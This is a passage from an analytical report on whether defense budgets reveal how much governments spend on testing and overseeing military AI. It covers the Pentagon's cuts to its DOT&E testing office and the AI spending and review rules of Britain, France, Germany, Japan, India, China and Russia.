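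By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a regular defense appropriations act for 2027. The stopgap in force continues the 2026 appropriations, which gave $1.96 billion to the three test lines and nothing to the autonomy group. Until Congress passes new funding, the autonomy group probably has to rely on what remains of its $226 million in reconciliation money.

The committees largely accepted the discretionary request. By early September the House had passed a defense authorization bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee had approved their own bills. The Congressional Research Service reported that all three would give the autonomy group its $1.0 billion. Section 837 of the Senate bill would also limit the group's funds until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier defense acts required. This form of control over autonomous weapons would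 not appear in any safety share because it costs almost nothing.

Both authorization bills also address test ranges, according to section titles posted by Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. The House version has a section on a test repository and regional test hubs for the Test Resource Management Center. The Senate version would withhold some of the center's money for containerized instruments until it reports on a common design for testing unmanned vessels. This condition suggests that legislators take the testing of sea drones seriously.

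The $53.6 billion in mandatory funding has to come through a separate reconciliation act, so its absence from the three bills doesn't mean lawmakers rejected it. Some members object to using reconciliation for this funding. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House appropriations subcommittee on defense, told Air Force officials in April 2026 that their priorities belonged in the base budget or in a supplemental request.

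Suppose Congress granted only the $60 billion in the summer's budget resolutions, about a sixth of the $350 billion mandatory request. If it cut every program by the same proportion, the autonomy group would get about $9.2 billion, or about $10.2 billion with its discretionary money. That total is roughly twice the amount in the three test lines. Congress could instead fund the group's full mandatory request, leaving only $6.4 billion for missile defense, munitions, AI infrastructure and all the other programs in the request.

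## Did the budget foretell the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office?

The 2027 request would cut funding for the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, by two thirds, but the office had lost most of its staff almost a year earlier. The office is a good test of whether budgets give early warning, because public records show when its funding and its work changed.

### Why Congress wanted independent testers

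Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to an August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress added live-fire testing in 1986. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts how Air Force colonel James Burton had struggled for years before then to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle carrying its normal load of fuel and ammunition.

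The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and the law bars a weapon's manufacturer from taking part. DOT&E approves the test plans and confirms that the services carried them out. The law requires the office to report its findings, which don't have to be favorable, although CBS News, in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, describes the evaluation as a "signoff" that every weapon needs before full production. As POGO notes, the defense secretary can go ahead with production, and Congress can pay for it, even if the office reports serious deficiencies, as it did with the F-35 fighter.

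The office's influence therefore depends on what it tells Congress and the public. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office is "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025).

### The order came before the money

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the order to cut the testing office on May 27, 2025. The office was to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. All other civilians were to get layoff notices or return to the services that employed them, and contractor support had to end within seven days. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

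The table shows the office's work alongside its funding. The staff figures come from GAO, the August count from POGO, and the funding amounts from the Pentagon's budget tables.

| Date | What happened to oversight | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hegseth orders the cuts | The office has $348.7 million for fiscal 2025 |
| June 2025 | Authorized civilian positions fall to 30 | The Pentagon requests $318.1 million for 2026, plus $98.0 million in mandatory funds |
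| August 2025 | Programs marked for operational test oversight fall from 251 to 152 | No change |
| January and February 2026 | Positions are back up to 45 | Congress appropriates $336.1 million |
| April 2026 | GAO's audit is under way | The Pentagon requests $112.4 million for 2027 |
| July 2026 | The office takes down links to its annual reports | Congress has not yet passed a 2027 appropriation |

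Appropriations for the testing office fell only 4 percent between 2025 and 2026, but over roughly the same period the office lost about half of its authorized civilian positions and its oversight list shrank by 35 percent.

The 2026 request would have been even more misleading. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) shows a request 19 percent above the office's 2025 funding, counting mandatory money. It is dated June 2025, a month after Hegseth's memo, but officials had probably prepared most of it before he signed the order. The request cut one line, for test activities and analyses, from $102.9 million to $76.5 million, but the extra live-fire money more than made up for it. Older plans also showed no sign of the cuts. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense*, the budget book for 2025, includes projections of about $137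 million to $143 million a year for the office's main line through 2029.

The funding cut appeared in the 2027 request, about eleven months after the order. According to the Department of War, live-fire testing would fall from $108.1 million to $11.0 million, the line for test activities and analyses would disappear, and the main line would fall by a third, to $101.4 million. Some of this work may be moving to two new lines outside the office's account, $9.0 million for "Live Fire Testing" and $23.1 million for "Weaponeering Code Sustainment", which concerns software for matching munitions to targets. If both lines replace work the office used to fund, the total cut is 57 percent instead of 67.

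A shortage of money cannot explain the layoffs, because the office still had nearly all of its funding when they began. The budget reflected Hegseth's decision only after he had made it. Contract records would have shown the change sooner than appropriations did, but not before the public memo. In early June 2025, a few days after the memo, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the nonprofit research center that did much of the office's technical work, received notice that all its tasks for the office were over.

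### What GAO found

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the reorganization, and GAO did so from January to June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing and organization before and after the memo, read IDA documents, and interviewed officials from DOT&E, the deputy secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service.

GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, although they also streamlined some processes. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped the IDA contract under which the data were stored. Cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs.

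Rank matters too, because the office has to challenge generals and admirals. Its senior executive deputies had roughly the standing of two-star generals in dealings with the services, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The reorganization abolished those posts and gave the deputy roles to action officers on top of their existing jobs. The office's director told GAO he was trying to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory positions.

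The audit is good evidence that capacity fell, but weaker evidence that weapons got worse. The warning that troops may receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls" comes from the action officers, who had just watched their colleagues lose their jobs. GAO did not report a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts, but undocumented faults are hard for an auditor to find, so the absence of a case is not very reassuring.

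Warren and Norcross wrote that, according to GAO, "budgetary cuts" had increased this risk. GAO's summary attributes the increase to workforce reductions. Someone who relied on the letter alone would conclude that the budget had predicted the damage.

### How many people did the office lose?

Published figures for the office's size before the order range from 82 to 126 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's audit for a figure of 126 positions, 106 of them filled, but an appendix to the same audit lists 89. A defense official quoted in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 personnel, 82 of them civilians.

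| Civilians before the order | What the figure counts | Cut implied by a reduction to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorized positions, in the main part of GAO's audit | 76 percent |
| 118 | Employees, according to CBS News | 75 percent |
| 106 | Filled positions, in GAO's audit | 72 percent |
| 89 | Authorized positions, in GAO's appendix | 66 percent |
| 82 | Staff, according to a defense official | 63 percent |

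Some of these figures count jobs and others count the people in them, but that does not explain why GAO gives both 126 and 89 for authorized positions. The missing 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganization eliminated, which have no row in the appendix's breakdown by unit. If so, 126 is the better baseline for the office as a whole, and 89 for the units that survived.

By January 2026 the office had 45 authorized civilian positions. That was half the earlier number by the smaller count and just over a third by the larger. The recovery was uneven. The cyber program had 9 of its original 10 positions, the space and strategic area 9 of 14, the naval area 8 of 15, the air area 6 of 14 and the land area 5 of 19.

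The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them or merged them with others. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth how far the staff cuts had driven these decisions, since an office with fewer people has a reason to find that fewer programs need oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per position rose from about three before the order to nearly four afterward, by the smaller staff count.

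### Duplication, speed and savings

The Pentagon's first reason for the cuts was duplication. Hegseth's memo described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law, and a Pentagon release said the change would show "greater trust" in the services and combat commands. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but its scope had grown over the years, and that scaling it back might make sense because it is also burdensome.

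LaPlante answered that the services and their contractors have reasons to cut corners, so somebody outside them has to check their tests. He said the Air Force's own test center may not have the clout to get a problem fixed. This argument is strong for DOT&E's reviews of the services' work but weaker for its other activities. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, acknowledged that it performed "unstated functions", such as looking for new testing technology, but said the services lacked the people to take them over.

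The second reason was speed. In a speech in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, soldiers are in more danger waiting for a weapon than using one with some undiscovered faults. That may be true of a simple drone in wartime, but it is harder to defend for a weapon whose faults would only show up in combat. Congress wanted operational tests because of such faults.

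DOT&E's leaders now also promise faster work. In the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), they say they want to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that testers find faults while they are cheap to fix. Sharing data earlier could improve oversight, but the office's judgment becomes less independent as it relies more on manufacturers' data.

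Golden Dome may also have contributed to the cuts. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cited sources who said the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing had helped trigger them. Zacharias suspected a similar motive. Neither account is proof, because Albon's sources are unnamed and Zacharias, a former official, was guessing.

The promised savings had not appeared in the office's appropriation by 2026, when Congress gave it nearly as much as in 2025. Warren and Norcross wrote that the reorganization had cut the budget by almost 80 percent, but this seems to be Hegseth's $300 million divided by the $377 million that CBS News gave as the office's yearly cost. Even if the Pentagon saved the full $300 million, that would be about 0.14 percent of its 2026 RDT&E budget, and a single expensive redesign could cancel it out. Critics point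 to the KC-46 tanker, whose remote camera system for refueling needed a substantial redesign, but that problem happened even though DOT&E existed throughout the tanker's development.

### Congress and the Pentagon disagreed

The 2026 appropriation is better evidence about Congress than about the Pentagon. In *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*, Capaccio reported in January 2026 that House and Senate negotiators had stressed the need to "prevent catastrophic failure" of weapons. They gave Hegseth 60 days after the bill became law to explain how the Pentagon would meet its testing requirements. The explanation was due in early April, but Military Times reported that the office had still not submitted it in May.

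Section 904 of the 2026 defense authorization act also requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The next budget request cut the office's funding by two thirds. Warren and Norcross say GAO's audit shows that a smaller office can't carry out those duties, though the Pentagon might argue that it can.

Congress cannot easily make a defense secretary hire the testers it funds. In fiscal 2024 it gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of the weapons that the services develop through a fast-track process, the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such efforts. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the process to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

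The two branches may now be moving closer together. The House bill for 2027 would fund the office at 62 percent below its 2026 level. If that becomes law, Congress will have largely accepted the cut it criticized in January. Outsiders forecasting how the Pentagon will test its weapons should therefore weigh the request and staffing more heavily than the appropriation, at least while the two branches disagree.

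### Ranges gained while testers lost

In 2025 DOT&E had 27 cents for each dollar in the shared lines for test ranges and equipment. The 2027 request would nearly double those lines in a year and leave DOT&E with 2 cents per dollar. An analyst who combined all of this money into one "testing" category would report a one-year increase of 64 percent, because the office is too small a part of the total to affect it.

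Better ranges still need testers, because somebody has to decide whether a test resembles combat and whether the results are good enough. DOT&E's annual report calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure, including for AI, and for a workforce with deep technical expertise. It also says that testers need to measure how tired, overloaded or frustrated operators become when they use complex systems, and that surveys are often the only way to do so. Those surveys bear directly on whether a person can really control an AI weapon, and they depend more on skilled staff than on new ranges.

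### Which AI programs lost oversight?

Public accounts of the cuts do not identify an AI weapon that the office dropped. The best-known program to leave its operational testing list is the Army's XM7 rifle, which has a computerized sight. According to POGO, the office had recently reported that the rifle and sight were unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The office kept oversight of the rifle's live-fire tests. Its 2025 annual report also still covers some uncrewed systems, such as the Navy's MQ-25 tanker drone and Army drones launched from aircraft.

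The evidence that AI oversight suffered is indirect. The reorganization eliminated two directorates, one of which handled emerging technologies, policy and strategic initiatives. The land area, which probably covers many of the small drones that ground troops use, lost more of its positions than any other. Action officers reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for any drone that has to work through jamming. LaPlante said the need for expert testers would grow as weapons relied more on AI and complex software.

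This has become harder to check. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and its oversight lists also became less accessible, according to a later analysis by POGO, which has archived copies. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that lawmakers were demanding an explanation. Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires an unclassified version of each report and that Congress has always meant the public to see it. Taking down a web page costs almost nothing, so no budget could have predicted it. But the removal deprives outsiders of some of the best evidence for judging whether budgets predict anything else.

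## What do British, French, German, Japanese and Indian budgets show?

Outsiders could follow the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office because the office has its own appropriation and GAO counted its staff. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India have announced AI spending, rules for military AI, or both, but outsiders can see little of what they spend on checking the AI.

### Britain

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended that the British armed forces shift toward autonomy immediately. The Ministry of Defence promised £4 billion for autonomous systems, more than half of it new money, according to its *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. It then took another year to publish a detailed spending plan. The Public Accounts Committee (2026), which examines government spending for the House of Commons, criticized that delay. The National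 Audit Office had earlier found that the equipment the ministry wanted would cost £16.9 billion more than the money it had, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*. Both bodies were concerned with whether the ministry could afford its plans, not how safe its AI was.

The plan finally appeared in June 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) raised the sum for autonomous systems to more than £5 billion over the four years to 2029-30 and listed four AI projects:

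- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, a unit that is supposed to deliver AI to the forces in sprints of six to nine months
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which provides software to support decisions across the ministry, and related work
- £80 million for software that helps land commanders make decisions
- £20 million for AI that handles underwater surveillance data

These add up to £300 million, 0.1 percent of the £298 billion Britain plans to spend on defense over the period. The ministry expects its real AI spending to be much larger, because AI is also part of other programs, such as a £1.8 billion network connecting sensors, commanders and weapons.

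Very little of the £300 million was under way by summer 2026. The ministry said in August that £7.2 million of the £200 million for the protected AI fund and associated initiatives was "existing committed activity" (UK Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). In July, the software for land commanders was still a concept without a program name (UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026)). Spending on uncrewed systems is a better guide to what Britain has done. The ministry said in January 2026 that it had spent over £450 million on them, including more than £300 million on research and development (Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2026)).

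British figures, like American ones, depend on what is labeled AI. The UK Defence Journal reported in October 2025 that the Ministry of Defence had more than 400 AI projects and programs. Three months later, a minister told Parliament that the ministry had awarded only two AI contracts since July 2024, although many other contracts included some AI (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)).

The AI section of the investment plan gives no sum for testing or assurance. The plan therefore doesn't show how the ministry pays for the duties in JSP 936, its 2024 rulebook on AI. The ministry's AI ethics panel discussed funding for these duties before the rules took effect. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024), "Responsible AI is not free", and the ministry has to budget for training, skills and technical assurance.

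By October 2025, 17 organizations, from the Army to the ministry's police force, had each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers submit a yearly statement on whether their organization follows the ministry's AI policy, and they must have evidence an auditor could check. They do not test or certify systems.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarizes the first statements, reports that in some organizations technical experts support the senior officer on top of their main jobs. The ministry considers this ad hoc help useful but expects to need more structured support as the forces adopt more AI. The biggest challenge across the statements was finding enough qualified and experienced people. The ministry published no budget or headcount for this work.

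It also concluded that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is the ministry's assessment of itself. Its admission that experts are scarce is more persuasive, because a ministry that wants to look careful has no reason to invent a shortage.

The shortage matters for AI that the ministry buys from companies. Under JSP 936, purchased systems must meet the same standards as those developed inside the ministry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). But the senior officers' statements describe inconsistent contract terms and organizations that lack the experience to judge what suppliers offer. In *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence promised further practical guidance, and a year later it said it was still turning the policy into guidance for particular uses. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market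 in Defence and Security*, also found that the maturity of AI assurance varies widely.

The UK Ministry of Defence gets little outside advice on AI ethics. Its ethics panel has no power to make decisions, and the ministry describes it as meeting several times a year (UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*). The panel's December 2025 meeting lasted an hour and a half and was its first since February. The ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future, and members asked to meet more often (UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025).

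Parliament has mainly pushed the ministry to move faster. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) criticized a "say-do gap" between ministers' speeches and the small number of AI systems that reached the forces, and urged the ministry to become more comfortable with risk. The committee deliberately left safety out of its inquiry because a House of Lords committee had covered it in December 2023, so the "say-do gap" is not evidence that Britain neglects AI safety. The Lords committee had concluded that the government's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" had not lived up to reality (Wired-GOV's *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*).

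*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. The ministry's own statement to Parliament in February 2026 supports the complaint about secrecy. It said that it does not routinely comment on how its AI projects perform, because doing so could harm national security (Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* (2026)). But it has promised a yearly update on the investment plan, starting by July 2027.

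### France

France has a clearer AI total. Its military programming law, which sets defense spending for 2024 to 2030, includes €2 billion for defense AI, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The sum covers intelligence, cybersecurity, maintenance, navigation, detection and imagery. The chair of a January 2025 hearing at the Assemblée explained that it also has to pay for a supercomputer called Asgard. The €2 billion is therefore a poor measure of how many AI weapons France is building, and an equally poor base for calculating the share spent on safety.

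In August 2026, *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), in the Journal officiel de la République française, added €36 billion to the program, bringing its seven-year total to about €436 billion. If the AI sum has stayed at €2 billion, it is a little under half of 1 percent of that total.

Some deputies have objected that the law does not divide the AI money by purpose. They proposed an amendment to reserve €500 million of it for AI that helps commanders, because they feared that more mature uses would take the money. In a later amendment, deputies objected that the bill updating the program still had no line for command AI (Assemblée nationale). They proposed a fund with a steering committee drawn from the general staff, the procurement directorate, the armed forces and the ministry's AI agency. Both amendments were about which capability should get the money, and reserving a sum for command AI would not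 show what France spends on checking it.

France's AI agency, AMIAD, began work in May 2024. Its job is to turn experiments into robust systems that the forces can use, according to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026). AMIAD's own slides (2024) describe its mission as putting AI into production. They set a target of 300 staff by 2026 and mention engineers, software developers and researchers. Software needs testing, so some of these staff must test what their colleagues build, but the slides don't give their number. Even a large number would not be evidence of independent testing, because the testers work for the organization whose success depends on delivering AI.

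One proposed change to the 2026 budget cited AMIAD and would have moved €10 million from the defense studies and foresight program to the ministry's support program (Assemblée nationale). That is about 3 or 4 percent of France's average yearly AI funding. It is unclear which body, if any, checks French AI projects against the principles France has endorsed, or whether state auditors have examined the projects.

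### Germany

Germany's best-documented AI purchase is a pair of contracts with Helsing, a military AI company, and Stark Defence for loitering munitions, drones that fly to a target area and destroy themselves in the attack. The defense ministry planned to give each company an initial contract worth €269 million, and options could have raised the combined total to €4.3 billion, according to procurement documents that the Financial Times obtained and DroneXL (2026) cited.

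In February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote on anything above that (Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026)). The caps more than halved what the ministry could spend without another vote. The committee also required the ministry to report on future spending under the seven-year agreements, according to DroneXL. The first orders came to €540 million, about an eighth of the potential total (*Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026)).

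The drones also have to meet qualification standards and the forces' requirements before the ministry can spend the full contract sum, according to osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering "Kamikaze" Drones*. This condition comes closer to tying money to test results than any other evidence from these five states. If the ministry enforces it, a company whose drone fails loses sales, so it has a strong reason to fix the faults. However, there is no published sum for the tests, and they may well concentrate on range and hit rate, which an army would want to know even if it did not care about civilians.

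The caps are weaker evidence of care than they look. The left-wing daily junge Welt reported that the committee limited the contracts because drone technology changes so fast that a model can be obsolete within months. The committee apparently planned the same limits for a third supplier, Rheinmetall. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* describes the arrangement as control by installment and notes another motive, the Greens' worry about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark.

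One of the drones, Helsing's HX-2, also raised doubts about its performance. Pflüger (2026), in *Kamikazedrohnen für die Bundeswehr*, published by an institute critical of the military, cites a Bloomberg report that Ukraine's army had canceled a repeat order of the HX-2 after problems in the field. The article also quotes a more confident forecast that the drone's test results would translate into high hit rates in battle, even under electronic jamming. Both claims could be partly true, since a drone can do well in tests and badly at the front. Pflüger wrote just before the committee voted to approve the purchase with its conditions attached.

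Members have limited time for such questions. According to Grosswald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), the committee had decided on 68 large purchases in 2026 by November 7, with 38 more planned before the end of December. That makes 106 for the year, or about two a week. The same year, members also had to settle a 2027 defense budget of €109.7 billion, plus €29.9 billion from a special fund. A budget committee is also not set up to judge whether the software in the drones it approves mistakes tractors for tanks.

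### Japan

Japan has specific rules for developing AI weapons but no easily identifiable budget for following them. On June 6, 2025, Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced guidelines for AI in the research and development of defense equipment. He linked the use of AI to new ways of warfare and to Japan's rapidly shrinking population (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). The guidelines carry out an AI strategy the ministry had adopted the year before (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025).

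Under the guidelines, projects go through a three-stage review of risk, law and technology. The ministry will not allow research on lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention (The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*). A ban at the research stage can save money as well as lives, because the ministry never pays for the weapon. The review covers drones and ships that would support crewed forces. However, the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) concerns development, so it is weaker evidence of how units will use the equipment afterward.

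The Japan Times identified two weak points in the review. Ministry officials do the screening, so they work for the same organization as the people who want the equipment. The review also depends on how much companies reveal about the data behind their AI, which they may regard as intellectual property. A reviewer who cannot see what images a company used to train a target-finding drone has to rely on the company's word or pay for more tests. Japan could reduce both problems by spending money on independent testers and access to data.

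It is unclear how much Japan spends on military AI or on the reviews, but the pressure to spend more is easier to see. Yamaguchi (2026) dates Japan's military AI efforts to the mid-2010s and says momentum grew after the 2024 strategy. In September 2026 the Defense Ministry presented an analysis of the US war with Iran, where American forces used AI to choose targets and means of attack. An official warned that Japan would find it hard to operate with American forces if it could not keep up, and the ministry called for making maximum use of AI while keeping humans involved (Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026)). It would be a warning sign if the budget grew while the number of reviewers stayed the same, but outsiders would need both figures to notice.

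### India

India set aside money for military AI much earlier, in 2019, when the government created the Defence AI Council, chaired by the defense minister, and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA). A task force had proposed spending ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion) a year on AI for five years, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. The Ministry of Defence allotted the agency ₹100 crore a year for five years, about $14 million a year at the time, and told each armed service to reserve another ₹100 crore a year from its own budget. If the Army, Navy and Air Force all did so, the total would have come to ₹400 crore a year, less than half of what the task force proposed.

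The agency's money was for AI projects, infrastructure, preparing data and training people, according to the law firm ELP (2019), which doesn't list testing. The agency was also supposed to set standards for developing and delivering AI projects, so the same body promotes AI and decides what counts as good practice. Five years of funding from 2019 would have ended in 2024, and it isn't clear whether the ministry renewed it.

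India's military published its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. Gowri (2026) describes the framework, the council and the agency as the foundations of India's defense AI governance, and argues that India still needs comprehensive regulation for AI in military operations. The framework is useful only if somebody carries out the evaluations, and there is no identifiable funding for that work.

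Most Indian military AI is probably funded outside DAIPA. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, the ministry's research body, received ₹26,817 crore for fiscal 2025-26 (Vision IAS's *Defence R&D* (2025)), about 268 times DAIPA's yearly sum. Parliament's defense committee has noticed that technology spending is hard to trace, and in March 2026 it proposed a separate budget heading for critical and emerging defense technologies, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Tech, New Tenacity, Old Tensions?*. Such a heading would help analysts estimate the total needed to calculate the share India spends on safety, but they would still need to know how much it spends on testing.

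### The five states compared

In the table, "not published" means that a ministry has reported on the subject in detail without giving the figure. "Not found" is a weaker claim, since the figure may exist in a budget annex or audit report.

| State | Latest documented AI spending | Money or staff named for testing and assurance | Who checks compliance | What auditors or parliament have said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
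| Britain | £300 million in four AI lines for 2026 to 2030, and over £5 billion for autonomous systems | Not published | Senior officers in 17 organizations, with an advisory ethics panel | Commons committee (2025): adoption is too slow. Lords committee (2023): practice falls short of the aim |
| France | €2 billion for 2024 to 2030 | Not found | Not found | Some deputies want money reserved for command AI; audits not found |
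| Germany | €540 million in first orders for two drones; AI total not found | Not found, but drones must qualify before the full sum is spent | Budget committee controls the size of contracts; AI compliance body not found | Budget committee capped each contract at €1 billion |
| Japan | Not found | Not found | Ministry officials, in a three-stage review | Not found |
| India | ₹100 crore a year for DAIPA from 2019, for five years; renewal unclear | Not found | DAIPA sets standards; body that checks compliance not found | Defense committee (2026) wants a separate heading for critical technologies |

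None of the five budgets shows how much is spent on AI safety or testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether states with better principles also spend more on testing. Britain and Japan have the most specific procedures, but neither gives a cost for them. France has the clearest total for AI spending but does not divide it between building systems and checking them.

Outsiders can infer little from the missing test budgets. Careful and careless ministries alike leave them out, partly because their legislatures don't require them, whereas the United States publishes detailed test budgets largely because Congress requires line-by-line justification. Ministries may also be testing without publishing a separate figure. A British team that follows JSP 936, for example, probably pays for its assurance evidence out of its project's budget.

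Staff figures would be more informative and easy to publish. The British ministry could add to its yearly update the number of qualified people working on AI assurance and the number of systems they reviewed. Outsiders could then see whether the shortage described in 2025 was getting better or worse as the £5 billion was spent.

### When a small sum misleads

Counting only budget lines named as AI can reverse the ranking of states. France's €2 billion over seven years averages about €286 million a year, while Britain's £300 million over four years averages £75 million, or less than €90 million, so France appears to spend more than three times as much. Yet Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told British legislators in 2024 that Britain was estimated to invest twice as much in defense AI as France and Germany. Both comparisons could be right if they cover different spending,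 and adding Britain's spending on autonomous systems would put it far ahead of the French figure. The committee that heard Soare's evidence acknowledged that it had only a partial picture because public data was lacking.

Percentages have the same weakness. Suppose Britain spent 5 percent of its military AI money on assurance. If that money means the four named lines, assurance would get £15 million over four years. Split equally among the 17 organizations, that would be about £220,000 a year each, enough for perhaps two or three specialists. If it means the £5 billion for autonomous systems, assurance would get £250 million, enough for serious trials.

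Testing also has fixed costs. If thorough trials of a drone model cost €20 million, they equal 10 percent of a €200 million purchase but only 1 percent of a €2 billion purchase, and both buyers learn the same things about the drone. A low testing share is therefore weak evidence that a state buying in bulk is careless, although a larger fleet will encounter more unusual situations and should probably be tested more.

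Even a high share of a small budget may be too little to pay for adequate testing. If DAIPA had spent a tenth of its yearly budget on testing, it would have spent about $1.4 million. Because Indian salaries are lower than British ones, that would have paid for more engineers than it could in London, but it would not have bought a range where soldiers could try out a drone against jamming, smoke and civilian traffic.

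## What can be learned about China and Russia?

China and Russia spend more on their armed forces than any other state except the United States, but they publish even less about military AI than the five governments above. SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025 and Russia $190 billion. Neither government seems to publish a total for military AI, so outsiders cannot calculate what share goes to safety. They can, however, read thousands of notices in which China's armed forces ask companies for AI.

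### What China's total leaves out

In March 2026 the Chinese government announced a defense budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion), 7 percent more than the year before, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026) describes this as the smallest increase since 2021. The slower rise doesn't mean that spending on AI is slowing, because the government could be moving money to AI from other uses.

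The official total also excludes some of the money most likely to pay for AI. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* lists some military research and development, parts of the space program and funds for wartime mobilization among the omissions. The total also leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same commission that commands the army.

Outside estimates are therefore higher. China's official budget for 2024 was about $231 billion, but SIPRI estimated $313.7 billion and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, estimated $325 billion. According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimated in 2025 that actual spending was 32 to 63 percent above the official figure. The gap has narrowed since 2002, when the Pentagon thought China might be spending four times what it announced. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget*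 cites a much higher estimate of $471 billion, which adjusts for China's lower prices.

If the Pentagon's range still holds, China will spend between $365 billion and $451 billion in 2026. That $86 billion gap is larger than the $54.6 billion the Pentagon wants for its autonomous warfare group in 2027, so China could pay for a program of that size without its total leaving the range analysts already consider plausible.

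### Russia's secret lines

Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a budget on November 30, 2026, that allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles to the military for 2027, according to Meduza's *Putin signs Russia’s 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026). Planned spending falls to 16.6 trillion rubles in 2028 and 16.3 trillion in 2029, according to the Russian news agency Interfax's *РФ планирует выделить на национальную оборону в 2027-2029 гг. более 50 трлн* (2026).

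These sums cover one chapter of the budget, "National defence". *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026), written for SIPRI, adds military pensions, housing, the National Guard, border troops and other items from elsewhere in the budget. This raises planned military spending for 2026 from 12.1 trillion to 14.9 trillion rubles. Cooper estimates 2025 military spending at 7.5 percent of Russia's economic output. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov put his own ministry's spending at 7.3 percent, so outsiders seem to know the total fairly well.

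Researchers know much less about what the money buys. Cooper calculated the secret portion by subtracting the lines that the government publishes from the chapter's total.

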